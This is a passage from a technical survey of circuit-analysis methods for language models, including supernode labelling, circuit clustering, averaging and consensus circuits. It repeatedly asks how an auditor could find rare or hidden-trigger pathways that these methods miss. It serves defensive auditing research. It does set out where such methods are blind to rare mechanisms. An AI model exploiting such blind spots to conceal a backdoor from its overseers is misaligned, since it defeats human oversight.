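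On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. GPT-5 mini was also given each question and the model's three most likely answers, so it could have guessed the intermediate step from those. Steering provided independent support, since doubling these supernodes raised the probability of the right answer and ablating them lowered it.

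Patel and colleagues also measured how well a description identifies the members of its supernode. A language model used the description to pick which one of ten features belonged to the supernode. It was right 93% of the time with automatic supernodes and 67% with handmade ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

They then tried the method on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had shown that language models add along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism, and most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet the same test gave a score of 87% on a sample of these graphs. A high score therefore indicates that a group is coherent and its description fits, but the group may still not help explain how the model gets its answer.

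The instructions to GPT-5 mini make the method particularly unsuitable for finding rare pathways. They tell it to leave weak or isolated features ungrouped, and say that a valid group should not look "like an isolated curiosity". This makes a graph easier to read, but a hidden trigger might also look like an isolated curiosity.

When Patel and colleagues applied their labeller to neuron graphs built with ADAG's code, it put only 22% of the neurons into supernodes, compared with 60% of transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. ADAG assigns every neuron in its graphs to a supernode, so some of its labels presumably cover neurons that have no simple description, even though its summary appears complete.

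### Where a rare effect disappears

Arora and colleagues chose the number of supernodes by hand, using 20 for medical advice, 64 for capitals and 256 for addition. They did not report how the medical results would change with 10 or 40 supernodes. Probe prompting has a similar problem because people chose its four roles. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features without using the roles, three standard criteria suggested 8, 10 and 13 groups.

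With too few clusters, a small group of unusual neurons has to join a larger one. ADAG makes this more likely by favoring clusters of similar size. This prevents one cluster from absorbing most of the graph, but a rare pathway might involve only two or three neurons and need its own small cluster. Averaging over prompts also hides exceptions. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.9 on 149 prompts and 0 on one have an average similarity of 0.894, so they will almost certainly be grouped together.

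The next loss comes from averaging the profiles within a supernode. In an invented example, a supernode has 20 neurons and the dataset has 150 prompts. Every neuron raises the logit of a refusal by 1 on 75 prompts and has no effect on another 74. On the last prompt, one neuron raises it by 10 and the other 19 do nothing, so the average is 0.5. A description that covers the first 75 prompts but ignores the last one still has a correlation of 0.997 with the averaged scores.

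If all 20 neurons had raised the logit by 10 on that last prompt, the same description would have scored only 0.47. The score can reveal a rare effect only if the effect is still strong after averaging.

The final step, from description to label, has no score. For the capitals supernodes, the paper gives two lists of short labels under the same numbers, and some labels differ considerably between the lists. Number 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other.

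An auditor could recover some of these losses with little extra work. The simulator already predicts a score for every token on every prompt, so the auditor can sort the prompts by the gap between predicted and real scores and read the worst cases. Comparing each neuron's own profile with its supernode's average would also reveal the neuron in the example, which is almost invisible in the averaged scores.

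## Clustering whole circuits: how models work out who received the gift

ADAG's supernodes do not directly show whether a model handles every prompt in the same way. An auditor can find out by keeping each prompt's circuit whole and clustering the circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for indirect object identification, a small task that researchers have studied for years. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", a language model should answer "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

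Swapping the first two names does not change the answer. If A is the recipient and B is the giver, the names in the prompt above, including the answer, come in the order ABBA. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to" has the order BABA and also ends in "Mary". Choosing the name that has appeared only once works for both orders. But a model could also have learned a separate method for each order, and we couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it had.

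### Why a head attends to one name

In this task, attention heads copy the right name to the end of the prompt. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot explain why a head attended to Mary rather than John. Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, explains this. It refines an approach that Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*.

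A head at position *d* in the text gives a score to each position *s* that it can attend to:

score(*d*, *s*) = *x*ᵈ · Ω*x*ˢ.

Here *x*ᵈ and *x*ˢ are the model's internal states at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix computed from the head's weights. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

ACC++ breaks the score down in two ways. First, it splits each internal state into what each earlier component added to it. Second, it uses singular value decomposition to split Ω into separate channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 Small. Each channel has one direction for reading *x*ᵈ and another for reading *x*ˢ. A signal is what one component writes in one of these directions.

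ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold, which for this task is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Suppose a head can attend to five positions and gives Mary a score of 3 and the others 0. Mary's weight is *e*³ / (*e*³ + 4) = 0.83, and the threshold is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. If three signals contribute 2, 0.7 and 0.3 to Mary's score, removing the strongest lowers her weight to 0.40, so ACC++ keeps only that signal as the explanation. A signal that added 2 to all five scores would not count, because it would leave the weights unchanged.

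ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and works backwards from head to head. It needs only one run of the model per prompt. For GPT-2 Small, each prompt took 5 to 10 seconds on a machine without a graphics processor, so 3,000 prompts would take about four to eight hours. Circuits for this task averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. Ablating or amplifying the signals ACC++ identified changed performance much more than doing the same to random signals.

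The method's main gap is that it does not trace what made an MLP layer write its signal, which is the reverse of the gap in attribution graphs. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, the published account goes from "Dallas" to a head that responds to "geographic associations" and then to "Austin", with no Texas step. An MLP layer may have carried out that step without the method detecting it.

### Distances, clusters and representatives

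Franco and colleagues compare circuits by treating each one as a set of signals, where a signal is an edge together with its direction. The Jaccard distance between two circuits is 1 minus their Jaccard similarity (the number of signals in both divided by the number in either).

The three invented circuits below connect components P, Q, R and S.

| Signal | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
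| P → R, direction 1 | yes | yes | – |
| P → R, direction 7 | – | – | yes |
| Q → R, direction 4 | yes | yes | – |
| Q → R, direction 6 | – | – | yes |
| Q → S, direction 3 | – | yes | yes |
| R → S, direction 2 | yes | yes | yes |

Circuits 1 and 2 share three of four signals, so their distance is 0.25. Circuits 2 and 3 share two of six, a distance of 0.67, and circuits 1 and 3 share one of six, a distance of 0.83.

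Average-linkage clustering starts with every circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. Here it first merges circuits 1 and 2, at a distance of 0.25. Circuit 3 then joins them at 0.75, the average of its distances to the two circuits (0.67 and 0.83). The result is a tree, and the user decides where to cut it. A cut at 0.5 gives two clusters, and a cut at 0.8 gives one.

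If we cut at 0.8, all three circuits form one cluster, and we represent it with the circuit that has the smallest average distance to the other two. This is circuit 2, at 0.46, compared with 0.54 for circuit 1 and 0.75 for circuit 3.

The directions affect the result. If we ignored them, circuits 2 and 3 would have the same four edges and a distance of 0, so the algorithm would merge them first. In the real data, the clusters also matched the prompt types better when the researchers compared edges instead of nodes, and better still when they added directions.

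Choosing a real circuit as the representative, instead of constructing an ideal average, at most doubles the average distance to the cluster's members. Let *m* be the best possible set of signals, whether or not any prompt produced it, and let *c* be the real circuit closest to *m*. For any other member *x*, the distance from *c* to *x* is at most the distance from *c* to *m* plus the distance from *m* to *x*. The distance from *c* to *m* is no larger than the distance from *m* to *x*, because *c* is the member closest to *m*. The average distance from *c* is therefore at most twice that from *m*, and the average distance from the representative is no larger than that from *c*.

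A representative is chosen to be typical, whereas SP-LIME selects for coverage and so favours explanations that add something new. Circuit 2 contains neither of the signals found only in circuit 3. Jaccard distance also ignores signal strength. If two circuits share 154 signals and one has a single extra signal, their distance is 1/155, or about 0.006, even if that signal decides the answer. An auditor looking for rare pathways should therefore not rely on the distance alone. The tree helps when a rare circuit differs in many signals, because it joins late and appears as a lone branch.

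### What the clusters contained

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, so the clusters don't show how it makes mistakes.

The circuits of GPT-2 Small split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and wording made no clear difference within them. But the circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many small clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In one comparison, the circuits differed because the wording "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station" added a "to" before the final one. The model used one of its heads a second time, apparently to distinguish the two uses of "to".

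The circuits of Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, did not form clean clusters. They tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred, and several clusters mixed name orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that the model responds to finer details of the prompt. Frontier models are far larger, so an auditor cannot count on finding a few clean clusters in them.

The two GPT-2 representatives both use head 9 in layer 9, which earlier research had identified as a "name mover" that copies the answer to the end. However, the summed signals this head receives at the final "to" have a negative cosine similarity between the two representatives. A list of components would miss this difference and suggest that the model does the same thing in both cases.

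The BABA representative is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". This method would pick the wrong person in the ABBA representative, because the recipient comes first. In that case, the name mover receives more general signals about parallel structure and repetition.

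The passages that most strongly activate the "second item" signal are mostly code and mathematics, such as the "2" in "arr2" after "arr1". This makes the label more believable, because the pattern also holds in text very different from the researchers' own sentences. But the comparison uses only one prompt from each cluster, and a difference in signals does not by itself prove that the two clusters are distinct mechanisms. A further test would be to swap the signals between the two kinds of prompt and see whether the model then picks the wrong name.

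The team also wrote 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages, but many of the signals between them were specific to one language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language only.

Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six pairs of languages, the average distance between mGPT's circuits correlated with differences in grammar (0.83) and in ancestry (0.88). Six pairs drawn from four languages are very little data, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

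### How many signals have a reliable label

To read a representative, an auditor needs to know what its signals mean. Franco and colleagues automatically labelled about 51,000 signals from 100 prompts. For each signal, one language model read the 40 passages that activated it most and wrote a short description. A second model then saw 20 of those passages mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description. The team counted a label as reliable if the second model accepted the activating passages significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for the number of signals tested.

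| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge (guessing gives 50%) | Signals with a reliable label | Chance that three signals in a row all have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 70% | 63% | 25% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 65% | 50% | 13% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 60% | 31% | 3% |

The last column makes the simplifying assumption that labels succeed or fail independently. It still shows why unreliable labels are a problem, since a circuit explains an answer through chains of signals and one bad label can break a chain. In a GPT-2 circuit with 154 edges, about 57 would lack a reliable label. In a Gemma circuit of average size, with 215 edges, about 148 would.

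A label can pass and still be vague. One with roughly the median scores for GPT-2 Small fits 17 of the 20 activating passages but also 8 of the 20 random ones. A gap that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the label would normally pass. A label with roughly Gemma's median scores fits 16 activating passages and 12 random ones, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

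These percentages do not cover the labels in the Jack and Kelly example. For the few circuits they analysed by hand, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that was too expensive to run on the full set. They also used Claude to help simplify the traced graphs into readable diagrams. They warn against treating automatic labels as established explanations and recommend that a person check them. An auditor who receives a representative circuit should therefore ask for each label's score and a few of the passages behind it.

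### How the choice of parts changes the answer

Li and Subramani (2026) also traced a circuit for each prompt in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five models and 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including the gift task. They measured how much of each circuit came from parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. The same model can therefore seem to use one circuit for a task or a different one for almost every prompt, depending on which kind of part is used.

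The coarse circuits were stable partly because they contained parts needed for every task. Ablating another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. On the gift task, however, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, presumably because the model performs that task mainly with attention heads.

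The circuits also depend on the tracing method. Two methods applied to the same task gave coarse circuits with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while one method applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. Distances are therefore meaningful only between circuits from the same method, and a cluster is more trustworthy if it appears with two methods rather than one.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs shared a core but differed outside it, and the features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. These results suggest a way to make a representative more informative: an auditor could label each of its signals with the percentage of circuits in the cluster that contain it. In the invented example, the connection from R to S would get 100% because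 it appears in all three circuits, while the other three signals in circuit 2 would each get 67%.

### Comparing graphs by shape

All these comparisons require matching parts, which is hard across models or between very different prompts. Another approach compares only how the nodes connect and ignores what they are. In 2026, Michael Kenney adapted a technique from biology to do this and built a tool called circuit-motifs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) presented it to Neuronpedia's users in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

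The technique counts motifs, which are small patterns of connection that recur in a network. Three nodes can connect in 16 ways. For each pattern, the tool compares the count in an attribution graph with the counts in 1,000 randomly rewired versions that keep each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. If a graph has 500 copies of a pattern, and the random versions average 300 with a standard deviation of 20, the pattern's score is (500 − 300) / 20 = 10. The graph's profile is its 16 scores, rescaled so that large and small graphs are comparable.

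Kenney analysed 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, on subjects from arithmetic to safety. The feedforward loop was more common than expected by chance in every graph, with an average score of 25.7. In this pattern, one node influences another both directly and through a third. For example, "Dallas" leads to "Austin" directly as well as through "Texas". Simple chains were more common than expected by chance in 97% of the graphs.

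Part of this result may come from the random graphs. Kenney intended them to have only forward connections, like the real ones. But he also reports that they had more cycles and two-way connections than the real graphs, which is impossible if all their connections ran forward. If some ran backward, part of the excess of feedforward loops only reflects the one-way flow of information in the model.

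The profiles were also similar across different kinds of task, with average cosine similarities between task types ranging from 0.90 to 0.998. The Dallas graph and the graph for a refused request for bomb-making instructions had similar profiles, although chains stood out less in the refusal.

A circuit's shape doesn't show what its nodes represent. A loop from "medicine" through "danger" to "refuse" has the same shape as one from "impatient user" through "skip the warnings" to "comply". Comparing shapes would also miss the difference at GPT-2's name mover if the same components sent it different signals.

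A circuit's shape can reveal little about its function. In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2015) simulated all of the nearly 17 million possible three-gene circuits in a simple on-off model. The circuits had 104 shapes, and every shape could perform at least 12 functions. The feedforward loop could perform 64. Most functions (77%) were possible with more than one shape. Payne and Wagner did not distinguish connections that activate a gene from those that suppress it, and doing so would narrow the range of functions for some shapes. The shape of an attribution graph also leaves its function uncertain, because the effect of a connection depends on its sign and on how the receiving node combines its inputs.

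Statistics about a graph can still help in deciding which cases to read. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from its attribution graphs. The classifier used measures of each graph's shape along with others, such as how active the features were. On arithmetic, it rated a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that did not use graphs. Removing the shape measures lowered this to 91%, the smallest drop from removing any of the three groups of measures.

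The classifier scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 70%. To catch 95% of the wrong steps there, it would also have flagged 80% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, so an auditor would need labelled errors from each kind of task.

To explain an error, the researchers still had to look at what the features represented. In one case, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the correct answer, 147.

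## What averaging hides: two mechanisms in one faithful circuit

Most circuit studies average each edge's attribution scores over all the prompts for a task and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that is faithful enough. They then interpret that one circuit as the model's method for the task.

Averaging makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. The procedure doesn't check whether it does, and returns one circuit even if the model has two methods. Rai and colleagues tested that case by mixing prompts from tasks they knew to be different.

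### Mixing two tasks on purpose

They used four tasks, including addition and the gift task. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains. In the fourth task, it continues a repeated list of names. For each pair of tasks, the researchers found one circuit from 600 prompts of the first task, one from 600 prompts of the second, and one from 300 of each. Every circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. They then tested each circuit on new prompts from each task separately. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

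| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, and the addition circuit does worse on entity binding than the empty circuit. But the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and beats the entity-binding circuit on entity binding.

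The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on addition as that circuit does. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary, at least once the entity-binding edges were present, and this left room for a second mechanism.

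The contrast was largest in GPT-2 Small. The circuit for repeated lists scored −0.47 on the gift task, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, at least as high as each task's own circuit scored.

The attribution scores in these experiments came from EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of disabling each edge. The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG. It also held in the one case where the researchers disabled every edge in turn, which is slower but does not rely on gradients. With EAP, a cruder estimate, it failed in two of nine cases. One of these failures shows that averaging can also lose a mechanism instead of merging the two. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, although half of the prompts came from each task.

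### Why a high score cannot reveal the mixture

Adding a second mechanism to a circuit normally doesn't disrupt the first, so the circuit's faithfulness stays high. In the extreme case, the full model contains every mechanism and by definition has a faithfulness of exactly 1 on every task.

A circuit can also score high while missing a mechanism. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 on 98% of prompts and 0 on the other 2%, where the model uses a different mechanism. If the full model's advantage over the empty circuit is the same on every prompt, the overall score is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93, above the usual minimum of 0.8.

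The same high score could thus come from a circuit with one mechanism, a circuit with two, or a circuit with only the more common of two. Scoring each kind of prompt separately would reveal the third case, if the auditor knew how to divide them. It would not distinguish the first two, because a circuit with both mechanisms also does well on both kinds of prompt.

### How small a minority can be

Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions of the two tasks in steps of 10%, so the smallest minority had 60 of the 600 prompts. In Llama, with EAP-IG, the mixed circuits stayed close to the single-task circuits on both tasks even at that proportion. In GPT-2, the gift task needed a larger share. At 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of the gift task's own circuit, and at 40% the two were equally faithful.

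They tested nothing between 0 and 10%, so we don't know how rare a minority mechanism must be before it drops out of the Llama circuits. A pathway that acts on one prompt in 1,000 is far rarer than any they tried.

When few prompts use a mechanism, averaging will probably remove some of its edges from the circuit before it removes all of them. In an invented example, the mechanism is a chain of three edges that score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 on the prompts that use it and 0 on all others. An edge needs an average score of at least 0.01 to enter the circuit. The first edge qualifies if at least 1.25% of the prompts use the mechanism, the second needs 3.3%, and the third needs 20%. If 10% of the prompts use it, the circuit includes the first two edges but not the third. A reader would see a chain that stops partway and might dismiss it as noise. Rai and colleagues likewise warn that averaging may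 only partly recover mechanisms that few examples use.

### Variants of a single task

Nobody would mix addition with questions about boxes by accident, so the researchers also checked whether ordinary datasets have the same problem. They wrote 32 variants of their four tasks and compared pairs that differed in one respect, such as the wording or the number of boxes. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other one in the pair.

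A circuit "transfers" if it scores about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit does. The researchers allowed for noise from using only 200 test prompts, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling those prompts. The median allowance was 0.056.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
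| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Every pair of repeated-list variants transferred in both directions.

One-way transfer is hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the 0.80 of the first box's own circuit. The broader circuit may contain the narrower one's mechanism and more, the two mechanisms may partly overlap, or the narrower circuit may just be a poor reconstruction. In GPT-2, the circuits for the two name orders, which formed separate clusters in the earlier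 study, also transferred in only one direction, and the circuit that failed to transfer had a faithfulness of just 0.59 on its own prompts.

The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Three of them, one in each model, came from replacing the names in the gift task with labels such as "Person X", which a human reader would hardly think of as a different task. Some of the other failures were marginal. In Qwen, the eighth box's circuit fell short by 0.059 on questions about the fourth box, where the allowance for noise was 0.053.

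Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer between circuits. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for two-way pairs. Even two circuits from different halves of the same variant's prompts reached only 0.58. An auditor comparing two circuits would benefit from first measuring how much circuits differ when the prompts are of the same kind.

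### Grouping the prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose to group the prompts first and find a circuit for each group, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their implementation, DCD-Cluster, has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. Mark those edges 1 and all others 0.
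3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on each group.

If a prompt has five edges with scores of 60, 30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first three make up 99.5% of the total, so the second step gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The edges that scored 60 and 9.5 now count equally.

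The third step reduces about 32,000 edges in GPT-2, or about a million in Llama, to 20 numbers, which are likely to represent rare patterns poorly. An edge marked 1 on half of the prompts has a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.001 for an edge marked 1 on one prompt in 1,000. Unless a rare mechanism involves very many edges, it will hardly affect the 20 directions the method keeps.

Given mixtures of different tasks, DCD-Cluster produced only single-task clusters in all three models. GPT-2's prompts formed seven clusters, four for the gift task and three for repeated lists, and the circuits from one task's clusters generally had little faithfulness on the other task. As a control, the researchers randomly divided the same prompts into groups of the same sizes. Each group contained both tasks, and its circuit was faithful to both, so random splitting just produced more mixed circuits.

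Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants. All the gift-task prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. But the cluster circuits divided clearly, with different circuits covering different variants, in only four of the seven pairs, and the circuits of random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping. Circuits from small groups presumably differ somewhat by chance, so an auditor shown two clusters with different circuits should ask how much the circuits of two random groups would differ.

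The within-task tests also gave the algorithm the right number of clusters, which an auditor would not know. For mixed tasks, the researchers used the gap statistic, an automatic rule that compares how tight the clusters are with what random data would give. It typically gave about ten clusters for datasets with two or three variants. The variants were also equally common in every mixture, so even in the mixture with the most variants, 13, each made up about 8% of the prompts. There is no evidence yet that the method can separate a much rarer group. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need testing.

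### Many circuits for the same task

All these comparisons assume that two different circuits mean the model did two different things. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a strong reason to doubt this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits for the gift task, using a method that learns which edges to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

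The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The team found 20 circuits this way, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges in at least one of these circuits, only 11 were in all 20.

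This is possible because a model's answer is the sum of many contributions. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the score of "Mary", and a total of 3 is enough for her name to win. Any three edges then make a working circuit. There are 120 such circuits, and many pairs share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this argument for language models under simplifying assumptions, including that the edges' effects add roughly linearly.

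Pooling prompts with different name orders made the 11 shared edges look indispensable. On their own, these edges gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and just three of them did so 86.7% of the time. When the researchers searched for a circuit across both name orders without those three edges, they found none with an accuracy above 80%. When they searched for a circuit for each order separately, they found accurate ones that used none of the three.

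The three edges still matter to the full model. Deleting any two of them cut accuracy to about 31%, but deleting any one left it at 99.8% or higher, so an auditor who tested one edge at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The number of different circuits found depends partly on how strict the test is. Chen and colleagues required only that the right name outrank the wrong one, whereas faithfulness also depends on the margin. Using another search method, they compared circuits trained to get the answer right with circuits trained to match the model's full output probabilities. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they were trained for the right answer and 34% when they were trained to match the probabilities. A stricter requirement rules out many alternatives but still leaves more than one circuit.

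Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as a real and causally relevant way for the model to do the task, but one among many. In an audit, two clusters with different circuits may therefore reflect a single mechanism described in two ways. Transfer tests are better evidence than edge overlap, but they are also inconclusive. If the circuit for one group of prompts fails on another group, a different circuit for the first group might have succeeded. In Llama, for example, the mixed circuit did as well on addition as the addition circuit and also handled entity binding. An intervention with a specific predicted result, such as the swap that changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, would be more convincing evidence.

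### Keeping only what recurs

If a single circuit may be partly an accident, one response is to find many circuits and keep only the edges that recur. The same rule can apply to text, by keeping only the claims that appear in most descriptions. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the explanations have in common.

When several explanations describe the same case, their disagreements are mostly error, so keeping only what recurs is a good filter. Suppose an auditor runs a method ten times on one prompt, and each run independently has a 20% chance of including a particular false edge and a 90% chance of including a particular true one. The false edge then has a 0.6% chance of appearing in a majority of the runs, and the true one has a 99.8% chance. The filter cannot remove an error that the method makes in every run.

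When the explanations cover different inputs, they may instead disagree because the model works differently on some of them. The same filter then removes rare mechanisms along with the noise.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for agreement across samples of a dataset. Its method randomly deletes examples from a dataset, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this many times. The method certifies a component as part of the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of these circuits, and as outside the final circuit if it is absent from more than that share. It abstains on the remaining components.

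For image classifiers, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images and used up to 41% fewer neurons. For GPT-2, they needed up to 80% fewer edges to match or beat the accuracy of ordinary circuits. In the circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and abstained on neurons that respond to birds, a spurious cue that the ordinary circuit had included. These results are good evidence that many parts that fail to recur are accidents of the dataset.

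The method also has a guarantee. With a chosen level of confidence, certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, where

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋.

Here *p* is the probability of deleting each example, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, *r* is 5. A random sample omits all five changed examples with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the changes can affect at most 41% of the votes, and a component that had more than 95% keeps a majority.

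The guarantee has a drawback for auditors, because adding five prompts with a hidden trigger to the dataset cannot bring in a component that the method has certified as outside the circuit. This stability keeps odd examples from changing the circuit, but it also keeps the circuit from showing what the model does on them. For example, the bird neurons are a distraction for someone studying how the model represents crocodiles, but an auditor looking for shortcuts might want to know about them.

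Li and Subramani kept the parts that recurred in at least half of a task's per-prompt circuits. When they raised the threshold to 85% of the circuits, the shared attention heads and whole MLP layers covered 61% of a prompt's circuit on average. Requiring them to appear in every circuit reduced this to 38.5%. Almost no neurons met the 85% threshold. Circuits made of learned features, which they tried in one model, were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits.

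The components that recur most reliably may also be the least informative. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the agreed circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Across the five models, removing the components that two tasks shared generally did more damage than removing those found in only one task's circuit. Addition was an exception. Removing the components exclusive to it eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

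Voting across prompts is also more likely than averaging to exclude rare mechanisms. In the invented chain of three edges, the strongest edge entered the averaged circuit when only 1.25% of the prompts used it. Under a majority rule, it would need to appear in the circuits of half the prompts, however strong its effect.

The term "consensus circuit" can also refer, much more narrowly, to agreement across an analyst's possible settings for a single prompt. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, March 2026) prunes one prompt's attribution graph with several different thresholds and keeps the edges that survive every time. This does not show whether the model uses the same edges on any other prompt.

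In the main example, the three pruned graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, and the largest retained 93% of the influence on the output. The consensus had 625 edges and retained 78%, the same as the smallest graph, so taking a consensus was no better than using the harshest pruning setting alone. With 25 settings, the consensus shrank to 180 edges and retained 72%.

Some evidence suggests that the consensus picks out important places in the model. Parekh disrupted the model's activity on 20 short prompts and then restored it at selected positions. On 17 of them, restoring positions in the consensus helped the right answer more than restoring comparable positions outside it. With a different kind of disruption, the same happened on 13.

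But in the main example, the 6,214 discarded edges, which appeared in only one or two of the three graphs, carried 45% of the influence. Parekh calls such edges "not mere noise" and suggests reporting them separately as possible alternative pathways. The components on which Anani and colleagues' method abstains could be listed separately too.

To filter out noise without losing rare mechanisms, an auditor could require agreement only between repeated explanations of the same prompt. A majority vote across prompts would delete an edge that appears on just one prompt out of 10,000, but if the edge recurs whenever the auditor varies the settings or the attribution method on that prompt, it is worth testing by ablation.

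## Finding pathways that act on very few prompts

Suppose an auditor has traced 10,000 prompts, and ten of them use a dangerous pathway. The pathway's main edge has an attribution score of 0.8 on those ten prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean score is 10 × 0.8 / 10,000 = 0.0008. A circuit that keeps only edges with a mean of at least 0.005 would omit it. The pathway is a hundred times rarer than the rarest mechanism in the experiments on mixed tasks, and SP-LIME would cover it only after more common features.

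Reading prompts at random is not much better. If a pathway acts on a share *p* of prompts, one random prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

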